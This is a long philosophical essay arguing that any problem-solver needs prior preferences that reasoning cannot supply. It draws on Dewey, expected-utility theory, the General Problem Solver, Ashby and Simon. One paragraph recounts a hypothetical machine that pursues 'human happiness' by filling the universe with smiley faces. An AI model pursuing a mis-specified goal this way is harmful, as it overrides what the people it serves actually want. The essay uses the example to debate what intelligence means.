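# Why a problem-solver must already distinguish what matters from what does not, and whether intelligence can supply the distinction

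## What the argument says and what its terms mean

A leaking roof is a problem only for someone who would rather have a dry room than a wet one and does not yet know how to get it. The same leak in an abandoned barn is not a problem, because nobody prefers the barn dry.

If a situation is a problem only because someone has a preference about it, then a problem-solver needs preferences before its intelligence has anything to work on. It must already distinguish what matters from what does not, so the distinction does not seem to come from intelligence. David Hume held a related view in the eighteenth century, when he wrote that reason serves the passions. AI researchers ran into a related difficulty, the frame problem, when they tried to get machines to ignore irrelevant facts. People who accept the argument still have to explain where the distinction comes from, and the candidates include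 natural selection, the needs of a living body, upbringing and the designer of a machine. People who reject it tend to think that reasoning can do more than find means to given ends.

### Problems and preferences

A problem is a difference between how things are and how a system prefers them to be that the system does not yet know how to remove. The system can be a person, an animal or a program. A preference alone is not enough. Someone who feels cold beside a working thermostat does not have a problem in this sense, because they know how to get warm. *Towards Solving the Interdisciplinary Language Barrier Problem* adopts a similar definition from the mathematician George Polya (a goal that a person can express clearly but cannot reach at once) and adds that one person's problem need not be another's. For example, a quadratic equation is a problem for a pupil who has never seen the formula,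 but routine for a classmate who has.

Computer scientists build the preference into their formal definition of a problem, though they do not call it a preference. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Complex Problem Solving with Large Language Models* (2025) defines a problem Π(X, Y, P) as parameters X, a set Y of candidate answers, and a predicate P that a valid answer must satisfy. For the roof, X is information such as where the hole is and how much money is in the bank. Y is everything one could do about the hole, and P is a test such as "the bedroom stays dry and the bill stays under £500". Without P, nothing in the definition separates the actions that solve the problem from the rest.

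*The Beginning and the End* (2013), a study of the meaning of life in a cosmological perspective, quotes the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who reduces nearly all problem solving to "appropriate selection", or picking one element from a set. For example, a child who is asked how to find a ball in a field must choose one of the few suitable paths from all the possible ones. Ashby argued that people can amplify intellectual power as they amplify physical power. But a selection is appropriate only by some standard, and increasing a machine's power of selection does not add to whatever standard it already has.

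### The argument in steps

1. A system can solve a problem only if the system, or someone on its behalf, has recognised a situation as a problem.
2. Recognising a situation as a problem requires preferring some outcomes to others.
3. Reasoning moves from premises to conclusions, or from goals to means.
4. So whenever reasoning yields a new preference, it starts from a preference that the system already had.
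5. So reasoning cannot have produced the system's first preference.

Step 1 includes the words "or someone on its behalf" to cover the pocket calculator, which recognises nothing. Its user wants to know the total, so the argument applies to the user.

The argument is about final preferences, which is what philosophers call preferences for things wanted for their own sake. Step 4 is therefore consistent with reasoning producing preferences of other kinds. Last week the owner of the roof had no feelings about slates. This week she wants forty, because she reasoned that slates would close the holes. Her preference is instrumental, meaning that she wants the slates because they lead to something else she wants, such as dryness. She may in turn want dryness for the sake of her health, but somewhere the chain reaches a thing she wants for its own sake.

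The argument depends most on step 3. The premises of a piece of reasoning might include the claim that a dry room is better than a wet one. If believing such a claim can by itself make a person want a dry room, then reasoning towards that belief would produce a final preference. Step 3, as stated, assumes that this cannot happen. Derek Parfit's imaginary man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays is a test of that assumption.

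### Dewey's felt difficulty

In *How We Think*, the American philosopher John Dewey (1910) started inquiry at much the same point as steps 1 and 2. He took three cases from his students' class papers and found five "logically distinct steps" in each: first, a felt difficulty; second, its location and definition; third, the suggestion of a possible solution; fourth, the development of that suggestion by reasoning; and fifth, further observation or experiment, which leads to accepting or rejecting the suggestion.

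In Dewey's plainest case, a student on 16th Street sees a clock at 12.20 and remembers an engagement at 124th Street at one o'clock. The trip down by surface car took an hour, so the student would be twenty minutes late going back the same way. The student compares the elevated railway with the subway express, takes the subway and arrives by one. Dewey locates the difficulty in a conflict between "conditions at hand and a desired and intended result". Without the wish to keep the appointment, the time on the clock would pose no difficulty.

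His other cases fit less well. A student who crosses on a ferry every day notices a long white pole with a gilded ball at its tip and takes it for a flagpole, then sees that it is nearly horizontal and has no pulley or cord. The student considers an ornament and a wireless terminal, rejects both, and concludes that the pole shows the pilot which way the boat is pointing. Another student wonders why soap bubbles appear outside the rim of a hot tumbler and then go inside. Nobody's plans depend on the pole or the bubbles. The conflict on the ferry is between a belief and facts that do not fit it. *How We Think* adds that the pole's qualities are not inconsistent in themselves and conflict only because they lead the observer towards incompatible conclusions.

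A defender of step 2 has to reply that the passenger prefers a consistent picture of the boat to an inconsistent one, or prefers knowing to not knowing. That is plausible, since other passengers presumably crossed every day without thinking about the pole. But the reply broadens "preference" to include curiosity, so a defender who relies on it cannot then count each new case of curiosity as further evidence for the argument.

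Dewey also allows that a difficulty may first be felt as uneasiness or shock, before there is any clear idea of what is wrong. So a system can recognise a problem without being able to state the preference behind it. Dewey's chapter offers no theory of where the preference comes from, so it can be cited for the opening of the argument but not for its conclusion.

### The regress of criteria

Choosing a criterion is itself a problem, which gives a second way to reach the argument's conclusion. Suppose the owner of the roof can have a cheap repair that should last five years or an expensive one that should last forty. The expensive repair costs less per year of dryness, but the cheap one costs less this year, and both criteria look sensible. To choose between them she needs another criterion, perhaps how long she expects to live in the house or how much she minds debt, and then she has to decide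 how much each of those should count.

Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, describes the same difficulty in ordinary shopping. A buyer may care about such things as sustainability, safety, beauty, price, reliability and bulk. Even a buyer who stops at 24 criteria must still decide how to weight them. Sustainability might be three times as important as safety, or one and a half times, or adding up scores might be the wrong method altogether. Heylighen uses the example to argue that nobody can write human values out explicitly for a machine. It also shows how the regress starts. Solving problem P₀ takes a criterion C₀, but choosing C₀ from among its rivals is another problem, P₁, which takes a criterion C₁, and so on.

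Such a series of criteria can go on forever, run in a circle, or stop at a criterion that the system did not choose using another. No finite system can complete an endless series. A circle, in which each criterion justifies the next, leaves unexplained why the system is in this circle rather than another. The remaining option is to stop, but even the decision to stop needs a basis. Dewey remarks that no fixed rule determines how far a thinker should carry each step of an inquiry, and that this depends on the importance of the case.

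The argument establishes only that a system relies, at any given moment, on some criterion it is not choosing at that moment. It does not follow that any particular criterion is beyond review. Next year, for example, the owner can question her horror of debt in light of the other things she cares about.

Every reasoner has some reason to accept consistency as a standard, but the best-known argument for consistent preferences, the money pump, does not supply the criterion at which the series stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the argument. Someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C, will trade A for B and B for C, and then pay to get A back. She ends where she began, with less money. If she would rather have kept the money, this gives her a reason to avoid preferences that run in a cycle,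 but no reason to favour one non-cyclic ranking over another.

### Two agents and three outcomes

Complete indifference meets every requirement of consistency. For example, suppose two agents, Anna and Ben, have the same leaking roof and the same beliefs about it. Tonight the bedroom will be flooded, damp or dry. Anna scores these outcomes 0, 5 and 9, and Ben scores all three 5. Each can wait, tie down a tarpaulin or replace the slates, and neither minds the work or the expense.

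| Action | Chance of flooded | Chance of damp | Chance of dry | Anna's expected score | Ben's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 5 |
| Tarpaulin | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 5 |
| New slates | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.6 | 5 |

An expected score is the sum of the outcomes' scores, each multiplied by its chance. For Anna, the expected score for the slates is 0 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6, so she should get the ladder. Ben does the same calculation correctly and gets 5 for every option.

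Calculating expected scores does not help Ben choose, either. If the chances of the three outcomes are p, q and r, his expected score is 5p + 5q + 5r = 5(p + q + r) = 5 whatever the forecast, because the chances add up to 1. Even a perfect weather report would not help him, since it could not make one action score better than another. For the same reason, no fact about the roof is relevant to anything he has to decide. Ben's value landscape, the set of possible outcomes scored from dispreferred to preferred, is flat, while Anna's has a slope.

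Ben has no more reason to wait than to climb the ladder. This makes him different from a lazy man, who prefers rest and so has a reason to wait.

One problem with the example is that nobody could tell from Ben's behaviour what he believes. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to work out a person's probabilities from the bets she prefers, but his axioms require that she prefer at least one outcome to another. Ben doesn't, so every bet is equally good to him and nobody can infer his expectations from his choices. The example therefore works only if beliefs are more than dispositions to bet.

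### What the utility theorem takes as its input

Anna's numbers were not derived from anything, and one might hope that decision theory could derive them. The standard result, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944, concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known chances. Suppose that an agent can compare any two lotteries and that her ranking is transitive, meaning that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Suppose also that she meets two conditions on how she ranks mixtures of lotteries, called continuity and independence. Then there is a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

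We can measure Anna's utilities by scoring the flooded room 0 and the dry room 9, then offering her a choice between a damp room for certain and a gamble that ends in either a dry room or a flooded one. We ask what chance of a dry room would make her indifferent. If she answers five in nine, the damp room scores 5/9 × 9 + 4/9 × 0 = 5, which is a record of her answer. Doubling every score and adding one gives 1, 11 and 19, which represent her preferences just as well, because only the relative distances between scores carry information. No such rescaling turns her scores into Ben's, because the multiplier must be positive.

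So the numbers come from a preference ordering. EconPort's economics handbook page, *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory*, likewise states that the theorist needs assumptions about people's preferences before constructing a utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the subject as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate.

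The theorem takes Anna's ranking as given, so it does not prove that reason cannot generate preferences. She may have inherited the ranking, picked it up from her parents or reasoned her way to it, and the theorem would hold in each case.

### Relevance, priority and two senses of intelligence

A fact's relevance to a goal is different from the goal's value, though the two are easy to confuse. Once Anna wants a dry room, the position of the hole is relevant and the colour of the ladder is not, because the position affects whether her plan works. That is a matter of fact, and a sufficiently good predictor could discover it, though doing so without first examining every fact about the house is hard, as Daniel Dennett's story of a robot and a bomb illustrates. Knowing where the hole is does not settle whether a dry room is worth a weekend's work. Heylighen combines relevance and value when he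 describes values as "relevance filters" that pick out which aspects of the world deserve attention. He may well be right that animals use the same mechanisms to judge both. Still, a system can have a definite goal and a poor method for finding the facts relevant to it, so a machine's failure to find them is weak evidence about where goals come from.

The word "first" in step 5 needs similar care. In logic, a problem presupposes a preference as a sale presupposes a buyer, yet nobody is the buyer before the sale; the two come about together. In time, the order is looser still. Dewey observes that feeling a difficulty and defining it often fuse into one. Jean Pretz, Adam Naples and Robert Sternberg, in the opening chapter of Davidson and Sternberg's *The Psychology of Problem Solving* (2003), put recognising the problem at the head of a seven-stage cycle and then warn that solvers do not always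 take the stages in order. Their example is a city short of parking spaces. Someone who comes to see the shortage as a surplus of idle cars may drop the goal of building car parks and organise car pools, so that the goal changes in the middle of the work. (The new goal still depends on an older wish, that people should be able to get to their jobs.)

Logical priority does not settle what caused the preference. Every problem presupposes some preference, but it does not follow that one preference came before all problems, just as everyone having a mother does not mean that one woman is the mother of everyone. Showing that there was a first preference requires step 3 and the assumption that the system had a beginning. If both hold, the system must have started with a preference that its own reasoning had not produced. Someone else's reasoning, such as a parent's or a programmer's, might have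 produced it.

Most of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. In a narrow sense, it means the ability to predict outcomes and to steer, that is, to find means to ends already given. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends a definition of this kind. Two minds that start from the same information will tend to agree as they get better at predicting, because there is only one reality to check predictions against, but they may still steer toward different outcomes however good at steering they become. For example, Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob has the opposite tastes, so a pineapple pizza is a failure for her and a success for him. In the supplement's account, a real mind can mix the two kinds of work, since good prediction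 takes planning. A physicist halfway through building an experiment, for instance, may find that it needs stronger magnets.

If "intelligence" is used in the narrow sense, the argument's conclusion is close to true by definition, because an ability to find means to given ends does not provide the ends, just as skill in translation does not provide a text to translate. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which claims that nearly any level of intelligence can in principle go with nearly any final goal, is also easy to accept under this definition. Yudkowsky and Soares openly choose their definition and say they do not object to people using the word differently elsewhere.

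Many people use "intelligence" in a broad sense that includes the ability to judge which ends are worth having. Heylighen recounts an exchange that involves both this sense and the narrow one. Yudkowsky imagined a machine instructed to maximise human happiness, which takes smiling faces as its measure of success and fills the universe with tiny smileys. Critics, including Bill Hibbard, whose proposal Yudkowsky was attacking, replied that reducing happiness to a count of smileys is hardly a sign of intelligence. The machine is highly intelligent only in the narrow sense, which leaves out the ability to judge ends. Showing that intelligence in this narrow sense cannot tell what matters therefore does not show that intelligence in the broad sense cannot.

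Part of the dispute is substantive. People can disagree about whether Ben, who scores a flooded bedroom and a dry one alike, has failed to understand something or is merely strange. Those who think he has failed to understand something believe that a person can be mistaken about ends, and that step 3 leaves out a kind of reasoning.

The popular objections to separating intelligence from values may not affect the argument. Heylighen holds that knowledge and values evolved together and that evolved intelligence is thoroughly value-laden. The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes a related claim, that beliefs and values cannot be cleanly separated and that some of what people call values changes as thinking improves. Both claims could be true and step 5 would still stand. Heylighen himself traces the first values to the need of living things to keep themselves going,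 which is not a piece of reasoning. Refuting step 5 would require a case in which reasoning, with no preference to start from, moves someone from Ben's scores to Anna's.

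## The General Problem Solver: a program that needs its goals supplied

The General Problem Solver (GPS) is a convenient first case because it kept its method of solving problems separate from the facts about any particular problem. We can therefore list what the program contributed to a solution and what somebody had to put in beforehand. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon developed GPS between 1957 and 1959. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes it. According to course notes from UT Austin, GPS was an attempt to build a mechanism that could solve problems in a new area, given specific knowledge about that area.

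### Means-ends analysis

GPS treats a problem as a matter of getting from one state to another. The initial state is how things are, the goal state is how they should be, and operators are the moves that turn one state into another. All the states that the program could reach by those moves make up the search space. A program could explore this space blindly, trying moves until it happened on the goal. GPS uses the differences between the current state and the goal to decide which move to try, a method known as means-ends analysis:

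1. Compare the current state with the goal state. If there is no difference, stop.
2. Pick the most important difference.
3. Look up an operator that reduces differences of that kind.
4. If the conditions for using the operator hold, apply it and return to step 1.
5. If they do not hold, set up a subgoal of reaching a state in which they do, and run the same procedure on the subgoal.

### Three disks on three pegs

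The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and, in its small version, three disks of different sizes. All the disks start on the left peg, largest at the bottom, and the usual task is to get them onto the right peg. A player moves one disk at a time, taking it from the top of a peg, and may never put it on a smaller disk. Each disk can be on any of the three pegs, and the size rule fixes the order of the disks on each peg, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible positions.

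Suppose a programmer gives GPS three differences to look for, in order of importance: the large disk is on the wrong peg, the medium disk is, and the small disk is. GPS starts with the large disk, which is on the left peg and should be on the right. Moving it there would remove this difference, but the other two disks are on top of it. Both have to go to the middle peg, because the right peg must be empty for the large disk. GPS sets up the subgoal of moving the medium disk to the middle, which requires the small disk to be on the right. The small disk is free to move, so GPS moves it there first.

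| Move | What GPS moves | Why | Large, medium and small disks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small to right | Frees the medium disk | left, left, right |
| 2 | Medium to middle | Helps to uncover the large disk | left, middle, right |
| 3 | Small to middle | Clears the right peg | left, middle, middle |
| 4 | Large to right | Removes the most important difference | right, middle, middle |
| 5 | Small to left | Frees the medium disk | right, middle, left |
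| 6 | Medium to right | Removes the next difference | right, right, left |
| 7 | Small to right | Removes the last difference | right, right, right |

No shorter solution exists. Move 1 puts the small disk on its final peg and move 3 takes it off again, so GPS generates subgoals that nobody gave it and that temporarily conflict with the goal. If a program has preferences at all, these subgoals are instrumental ones, like the owner's wish for slates, because none of them would arise without the goal.

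### Any position could be the goal

Every move in the puzzle is reversible, and a player can get from any position to any other in at most seven moves, so the programmer could name any of the 27 positions as the goal. Suppose she names the position after move 2, with the large disk on the left, the medium disk in the middle and the small disk on the right. GPS reaches it in two moves and stops, using the same operators, differences and order of importance as before. Going on to move 3 would now be a mistake. Pairing every starting position with every different goal gives 27 × 26 = 702 problems.

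The operators do make some positions easier to reach than others. Most positions allow three legal moves, but the three positions with all the disks on one peg allow only two, since only the small disk can move. A program that picked legal moves at random would, in the long run, spend 2/78 of its time in each of those three positions and 3/78 in each of the other 24. If being easier to reach by chance counted as being favoured, the traditional goal would be among the three least favoured positions. But the program would not stay in the positions it visits most. It would need a test for when to stop, and the operators do not contain one.

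### What the programmers supplied

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed five things that GPS needs before it can start work. In the Tower of Hanoi they are:

1. a description of the goal state, or a test for it, such as "all three disks are on the right peg";
2. terms for describing states, which here cover disks and pegs but not the colour of the disks or the time of day;
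3. operators, with the conditions for using them;
4. differences, with tests that detect them;
5. a table that connects each difference with the operators relevant to reducing it.

The programmer also has to supply the order of importance. If the programmer ranked the small disk first, GPS would start by putting it in its final place and would then have to undo that work to move the other two.

A cleverer program could find some of these items for itself. The order of importance, for example, follows from the conditions on the operators. The large disk can move only when both of the others are out of the way, the medium disk can move when the small one is out of the way, and the small disk can always move. A program that compared these conditions could work out that it should deal with the large disk first. Simon also mentions a program he had recently built with John Hayes, which read a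 puzzle's instructions in ordinary language and turned them into input for a solver like GPS. That program did some of the work of choosing terms and operators, but the goal still came from whoever wrote the instructions. It could not have worked out the goal from the operators, because they are the same for all 27 goals.

Some critics thought that the people who set up a problem for GPS had done all the real problem solving. Newell and Simon had a good answer. If the critics were right, a person given several tasks of the same kind would find only the first one a problem, because the setup would already be done for the rest. But someone who fully understands the Tower of Hanoi still has to work at it when she gets a new goal. GPS did that kind of work, and the argument about preferences does not depend on denying it.

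### What a selection criterion costs

The cyberneticist Ross Ashby reduced problem solving to appropriate selection. He thought the difficulty lay in selecting among possible answers, which are easy to produce. His *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956) gives the example of an equation of 13 symbols, each from a set of 50, which takes about 73 binary digits to write down. If a molecule's turn left or right after each collision counts as one digit, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce this equation over a hundred thousand times a second, along with all the wrong ones. A child who doodles equations has the same problem, but writes fewer and selects more carefully with mathematical experience.

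Ashby measured selection in bits, counting a choice of one from N options as log₂ N bits. Someone who needs a plumber, knows only Brown and Green, and chooses Green has made a one-bit selection. A secretary who then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000 makes a selection of 15.6 bits. The small selection led to the large one, and Ashby concluded that a machine could likewise select more than its designer had.

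Ashby's design works by rejecting states that fail to meet a wanted condition. The designer builds a part that settles only when the condition holds, and that keeps disturbing the rest of the system until then. In Ashby's machine, the homeostat, the condition was that four needles should all be stable at the centre. The machine had about 300,000 random combinations of settings, and it kept changing the settings until the needles settled. Ashby chose the centre as the goal, but he did not foresee which combinations would achieve it.

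We can roughly measure how much information the goal supplies in the Tower of Hanoi. Naming one position out of 27 takes log₂ 27, or about 4.8 bits. From the starting position there are at most 2 × 3⁶ = 1,458 sequences of seven legal moves, and only one ends with every disk on the right, so finding it is a selection of up to 10.5 bits. The programmer's share is larger if we also count the differences and the table, but she can reuse those for the other 701 problems.

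The amount of information needed to select the goal depends on what else she might have chosen. If she considers only the three positions with all the disks on one peg, selecting one takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Ashby says the same of an economic problem, in which "we first select what we want". This might be fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and an income above £500 a year for every family. The size of that selection depends on which other conditions people could have named.

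So a criterion can take few bits to specify. But each of the 27 positions takes the same 4.8 bits, so the number of bits doesn't help in choosing between them. Measuring how far a criterion narrows the options doesn't show whether the remaining ones are worth having.

A machine could perhaps amplify the choice of criterion as well, but it would need a further criterion to choose by. Ashby notes that a gardener who picks a sieve is selecting the thing that will select the stones. Someone could build a machine that picks sieves, but it would need a test for a good sieve, such as whether seedlings grow in the soil that comes through. That test would be there because somebody wanted seedlings, so the machine would save the gardener some labour but take over only a choice of means.

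Ashby also says less about where the options come from. *Intelligence*, an entry in Principia Cybernetica Web's dictionary, defines intelligence as the ability to draw appropriate distinctions and to choose well among the things distinguished. It notes that Ashby dealt largely with choosing. In GPS, the programmer had already drawn the distinctions when she decided that a state consists of disks on pegs. A distinction is appropriate only for some purpose, so drawing distinctions needs a standard as much as choosing does.

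### Why no search method is best for everything

A search can be better than guesswork only if the acceptable options form some pattern. In one of Ashby's examples, a searcher wants to land on any of 40 black squares on a board. If the black squares are scattered at random, she can only search at random and needs about 3.6 trials on average. If she knows instead that the board is divided into chequered quadrants and all-white ones, two white squares in a row show that she is in a white quadrant. She then jumps four squares, and the average falls to about 2.4 trials.

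David Wolpert and William Macready published a general result of this kind in 1997, the no-free-lunch theorem for search. Suppose there are finitely many places to look, each place holds one of finitely many values, and a search never looks in the same place twice. Then all search methods do equally well on average across every possible assignment of values to places, however we score the values they find.

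The smallest interesting case has two places, *a* and *b*, each holding a 0 or a 1. There are 2 × 2 = 4 ways to fill them, and each way is a function. The searcher wants to find a 1.

| Function | Value at *a* | Value at *b* | Looks needed if *a* is first | Looks needed if *b* is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no 1 to find | no 1 to find |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

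Whichever place she tries first, she finds a 1 on the first look for two of the functions, on the second look for one, and never for the remaining one. The first value doesn't help her predict the second. If *a* holds a 0, functions 1 and 2 are still possible, and *b* holds a 0 in one of them and a 1 in the other. With more places, too, the values she has already seen carry no information about the rest as long as every function counts equally, so a clever rule for choosing the next place can't use them to find a 1 sooner.

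The theorem leaves open whether a general problem-solver is possible, because it gives every function equal weight and real problems are not drawn that way. Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, argue that the learning problems people care about share a great deal of structure. They discuss machine learning, for which Wolpert had published a related theorem in 1996, but the point about equal weights applies to search too.

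Goldblum and colleagues describe structure in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that outputs a given piece of data. A million ones in a row have a very short program, but a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the list of tosses itself. Most possible data are like the coin tosses. There are 2ⁿ sequences of n binary digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs more than ten digits shorter than that, so fewer than one sequence in a thousand can have such a program. An average over all possible functions is therefore mostly an average over functions without a pattern, and Goldblum and colleagues say that objects of this kind are extremely uncommon in practice. They also cite 2013 work by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, according to which a preference for simple answers is enough for learning when the data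 are simple.

So a good searcher does need some bias before it starts. But the bias is an expectation about how things are, and it works for any goal, so it doesn't support the claim that value comes first. Suppose experience has shown that function 2 turns up seven times in ten and each of the others once in ten. Someone who wants a 1 should look at *b* first, because functions 2 and 4 both have a 1 there, and she will succeed at once eight times in ten. Someone who wants a 0 should look at *a* first, and by the same reasoning will succeed at once eight times in ten. They know the same things about the world, but they should look in different places because they have different goals.

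A preference for simplicity could perhaps serve as a goal, but somebody would still have to give the program that preference. It might also fail to pick out a single position. A program that headed for the position with the shortest description would favor "all on the right" over "large on the left, medium in the middle, small on the right", but "all in the middle" and "all on the left", where the disks start, are about as short.

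### Simon on problems that begin vague

Few problems outside puzzle books come with a goal state and a table of operators. Simon called a problem well structured to the extent that it has such things, including a definite test for a solution, and ill structured if it lacks them. Many people suspected that programs like GPS could never handle ill-structured problems. Simon replied in 1973 that no real boundary separates the two kinds. Most problems start out ill structured and become well structured as people prepare them for a solver.

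In Simon's main example, an architect has to design a house for a client who has mentioned only the size of the family and a budget. There is no definite test for a good design yet, and nobody could list all the materials the architect might consider, which for Simon include ice and camel hides. But the architect does not need a complete list. The task brings to mind a general plan of work and some things to settle early, such as whether the house will have one storey or several. Later the architect turns to the heating and recalls, or finds in a handbook, that the system should keep the house at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is 5 below zero outside. Designing a heating system to that specification is a fairly well-structured problem.

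Simon proposed that a machine could do the same with two parts. One is a solver like GPS, which works on one small, definite problem at a time. The other is a retrieval system, which recognises features of the current problem and brings in further goals, constraints and alternatives from a large memory. He found a similar pattern in Sir Oswyn Murray's account of how the British navy designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord and his assistant set out the speed, range, armour and offensive qualities they wanted in general terms. Specialists in areas such as engines, guns, torpedoes and wireless then added their own requirements, until about fourteen departments had a part in the final arrangements.

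Simon thought artificial intelligence would not need new kinds of mechanism. His account describes solvers that acquire their criteria while they work, so it bears on where standards come from, although he was not trying to explain that.

A problem-solver need not have all its criteria before it starts, so one version of the argument needs correcting. In Simon's example, nobody thinks about keeping the house at 70 degrees until the heating comes up. Simon adds that an architect who designs the façade before the floor plan will produce a different kind of house from one who arranges the rooms first, and may do so without ever deciding on a style. So the initial preference can be quite general, such as "a house for this family at about this price", and the standards the finished house meets can depend a good deal on the order of the work.

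Most of the need for a prior preference, though, has only moved to the sources of the requirements, which were the client, the architect's training, handbooks and specialists. The handbook gives a figure for room temperature because people dislike being cold. The retrieval system brings up that figure by recognition, without reasoning about whether warmth is good. This plausibly explains how the regress of criteria stops in practice, since the architect remembers a standard and uses it. Whether that standard is warmth or something else depends on what went into the memory.

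Chess is a smaller example of the same thing. In principle a position has a best move, but no chess program of Simon's day could calculate it, so the program maximised an approximate score. If high-scoring moves kept losing games, the programmer had a good reason to change the scoring, because the score was meant to help the program win. But nothing that happens in a game gives the program a reason to prefer losing to winning.

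The navy had no such fixed standard. Late in the design, the departments' requirements usually conflicted, and according to Murray a conference agreed on the compromises "which will least impair the value of the ship". Simon says that designers may then sacrifice some criteria for others, but he does not describe how they decide which. No department could settle this from its own requirements. The torpedo specialists' standards, for example, include no measure of how much armour a torpedo is worth. So the people at the conference must have brought some view of what the ship was for.

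Simon also says that some appropriate criteria may stay dormant throughout a design because nothing brings them to mind, which suggests that the preferences exist apart from the problem solving. A house can fail by a standard the architect never considered, because somebody has to live there. Simon mentions that leaking roofs did not greatly disturb Frank Lloyd Wright, who presumably did not design his roofs to leak, but they may have disturbed his clients more.

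Simon's architect also starts with a commission. The instruction to "design a house" may be vague, but somebody has already decided that there should be a house, which gives the retrieval system something to respond to. Simon's scheme does not cover an architect who notices, without being asked, that a street needs a house, or a program that chooses its own tasks.

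## People and programs that find their own problems

Step 1 of the argument puts recognising a problem before solving it, but doesn't establish whether the two require different abilities. If finding a problem is just more problem-solving, a good enough solver could find its own problems, and it might seem that nobody would need to tell it what matters.

### Cats that got out by accident

In *Problem Solving*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1957) wrote that recognising a problem that is solvable and worth solving is a discovery in its own right. In one of his examples, cats escape from a cage without making any such discovery. The psychologists Edwin Guthrie and George Horton put the cats in a cage that opened when they touched a small pole in the middle of the floor. Cats that touched it by accident got out, and when they were put back, they repeated exactly the same movement.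 Polanyi thought that the cage had offered the cats no intelligible problem, and that intelligence had played a negligible part in their escape.

He contrasted them with Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzees. A chimpanzee that sees bananas out of reach beyond its cage becomes unusually calm and looks around, instead of straining after them or giving up. One ape tried to break a board off a wooden case, hit out towards the bananas with a stalk of straw, then played with a companion for about ten minutes. When a shout interrupted the game, it saw a stick attached to the roof and went for it at once. Polanyi took this as a sign that the ape had kept the problem at the back of its mind while it played.

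If the cats wanted to get out, they had a problem in the ordinary sense, because they disliked their situation and did not know how to end it. In Polanyi's stricter sense, an animal sees a problem only if it also suspects, rightly or wrongly, that there is a solution to find. Someone who thinks nothing can be done about a leaking roof would still prefer a dry room, but has not seen a problem in this sense. So a preference may be necessary for recognising a problem, but it is not enough.

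The cats also cause some trouble for step 1, the claim that nobody solves a problem unless someone has recognised it. In the laboratory, the experimenters recognised the problem when they built the cage and decided that getting out would count as success. But a cat that happens to lean on a loose board and fall out of a garden shed also escapes, with no experimenter involved. Step 1 is true only if lucky escapes do not count as solving. That restriction is reasonable, since the cat in the shed used no problem-solving ability, but it makes the step narrower than it looks.

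Guthrie and Horton's cats may have kept repeating their "solution", rubbing against the pole, to greet the psychologists rather than to escape. Rubbing is how cats greet people, and in 1979 Bruce Moore and Susan Stuttard reported that cats rub against a pole like this when they can see a person, whether or not the rubbing opens anything.

Polanyi also remarks that nothing is a problem in itself. A chess problem means nothing to a chimpanzee, and a great master sees the answer without effort, so it puzzles only a player whose ability roughly matches its difficulty. A scientist choosing what to work on therefore has to guess whether a solution exists, whether it is within reach, and whether it would be worth the talent, labour and money. The first two guesses are predictions, which intelligence in the narrow sense covers. The third also requires a view about what is worth having.

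### Art students with an hour to draw

The best-known attempt to measure problem finding in people dates from 1964, when the psychologists Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Jacob Getzels watched 31 art students in Chicago each make a drawing. *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, an MIT Press Reader article by one of Csikszentmihalyi's former doctoral students, describes the set-up. Each student came alone to a studio with 27 objects, including a glass prism, an old book, some grapes and a gearshift. The student had one hour to choose any number of them, arrange them on an empty table and draw the result.

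About half the students quickly settled on an arrangement and spent the hour drawing it. Others kept handling and rearranging the objects. Some were still doing so after 50 minutes and had to finish in a panic, according to Boing Boing's *A 1964 art school study predicted who would still be painting* (2026). The psychologists called this discovery-oriented behaviour in their original paper, now the opening chapter of *The Collected Works of Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi*. They scored it by how many objects a student handled, how closely the student explored them, and how unusual the student's choice of objects was compared with other students' choices. They also recorded how late the final composition took shape.

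Five art experts then rated the unsigned drawings. Students who had done more problem finding tended to get higher ratings for originality. Problem finding correlated less strongly with ratings for craftsmanship, which is some evidence that finding something to draw and drawing it well are different abilities.

Csikszentmihalyi traced the students five years after graduation, about seven years after the drawing session. Boing Boing reports that eight of the 11 who had ranked lowest for problem finding had quit art entirely, while the top-ranked students were still painting. He and Getzels reported in 1988 that problem finding was still related to artistic success after about 18 years. *Problem finding in art*, a page from the Dutch arts university HKU, says that a 1985 study by Moore found the same pattern in school pupils who were writing.

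These numbers are small. Retellings disagree on how many students Csikszentmihalyi found again, with Boing Boing giving 27 and HKU all 31. HKU also says that about half of them had given up art. At that rate, five or six of any 11 students would have quit by chance, so the eight who quit among the 11 lowest-ranked are only two or three more than expected.

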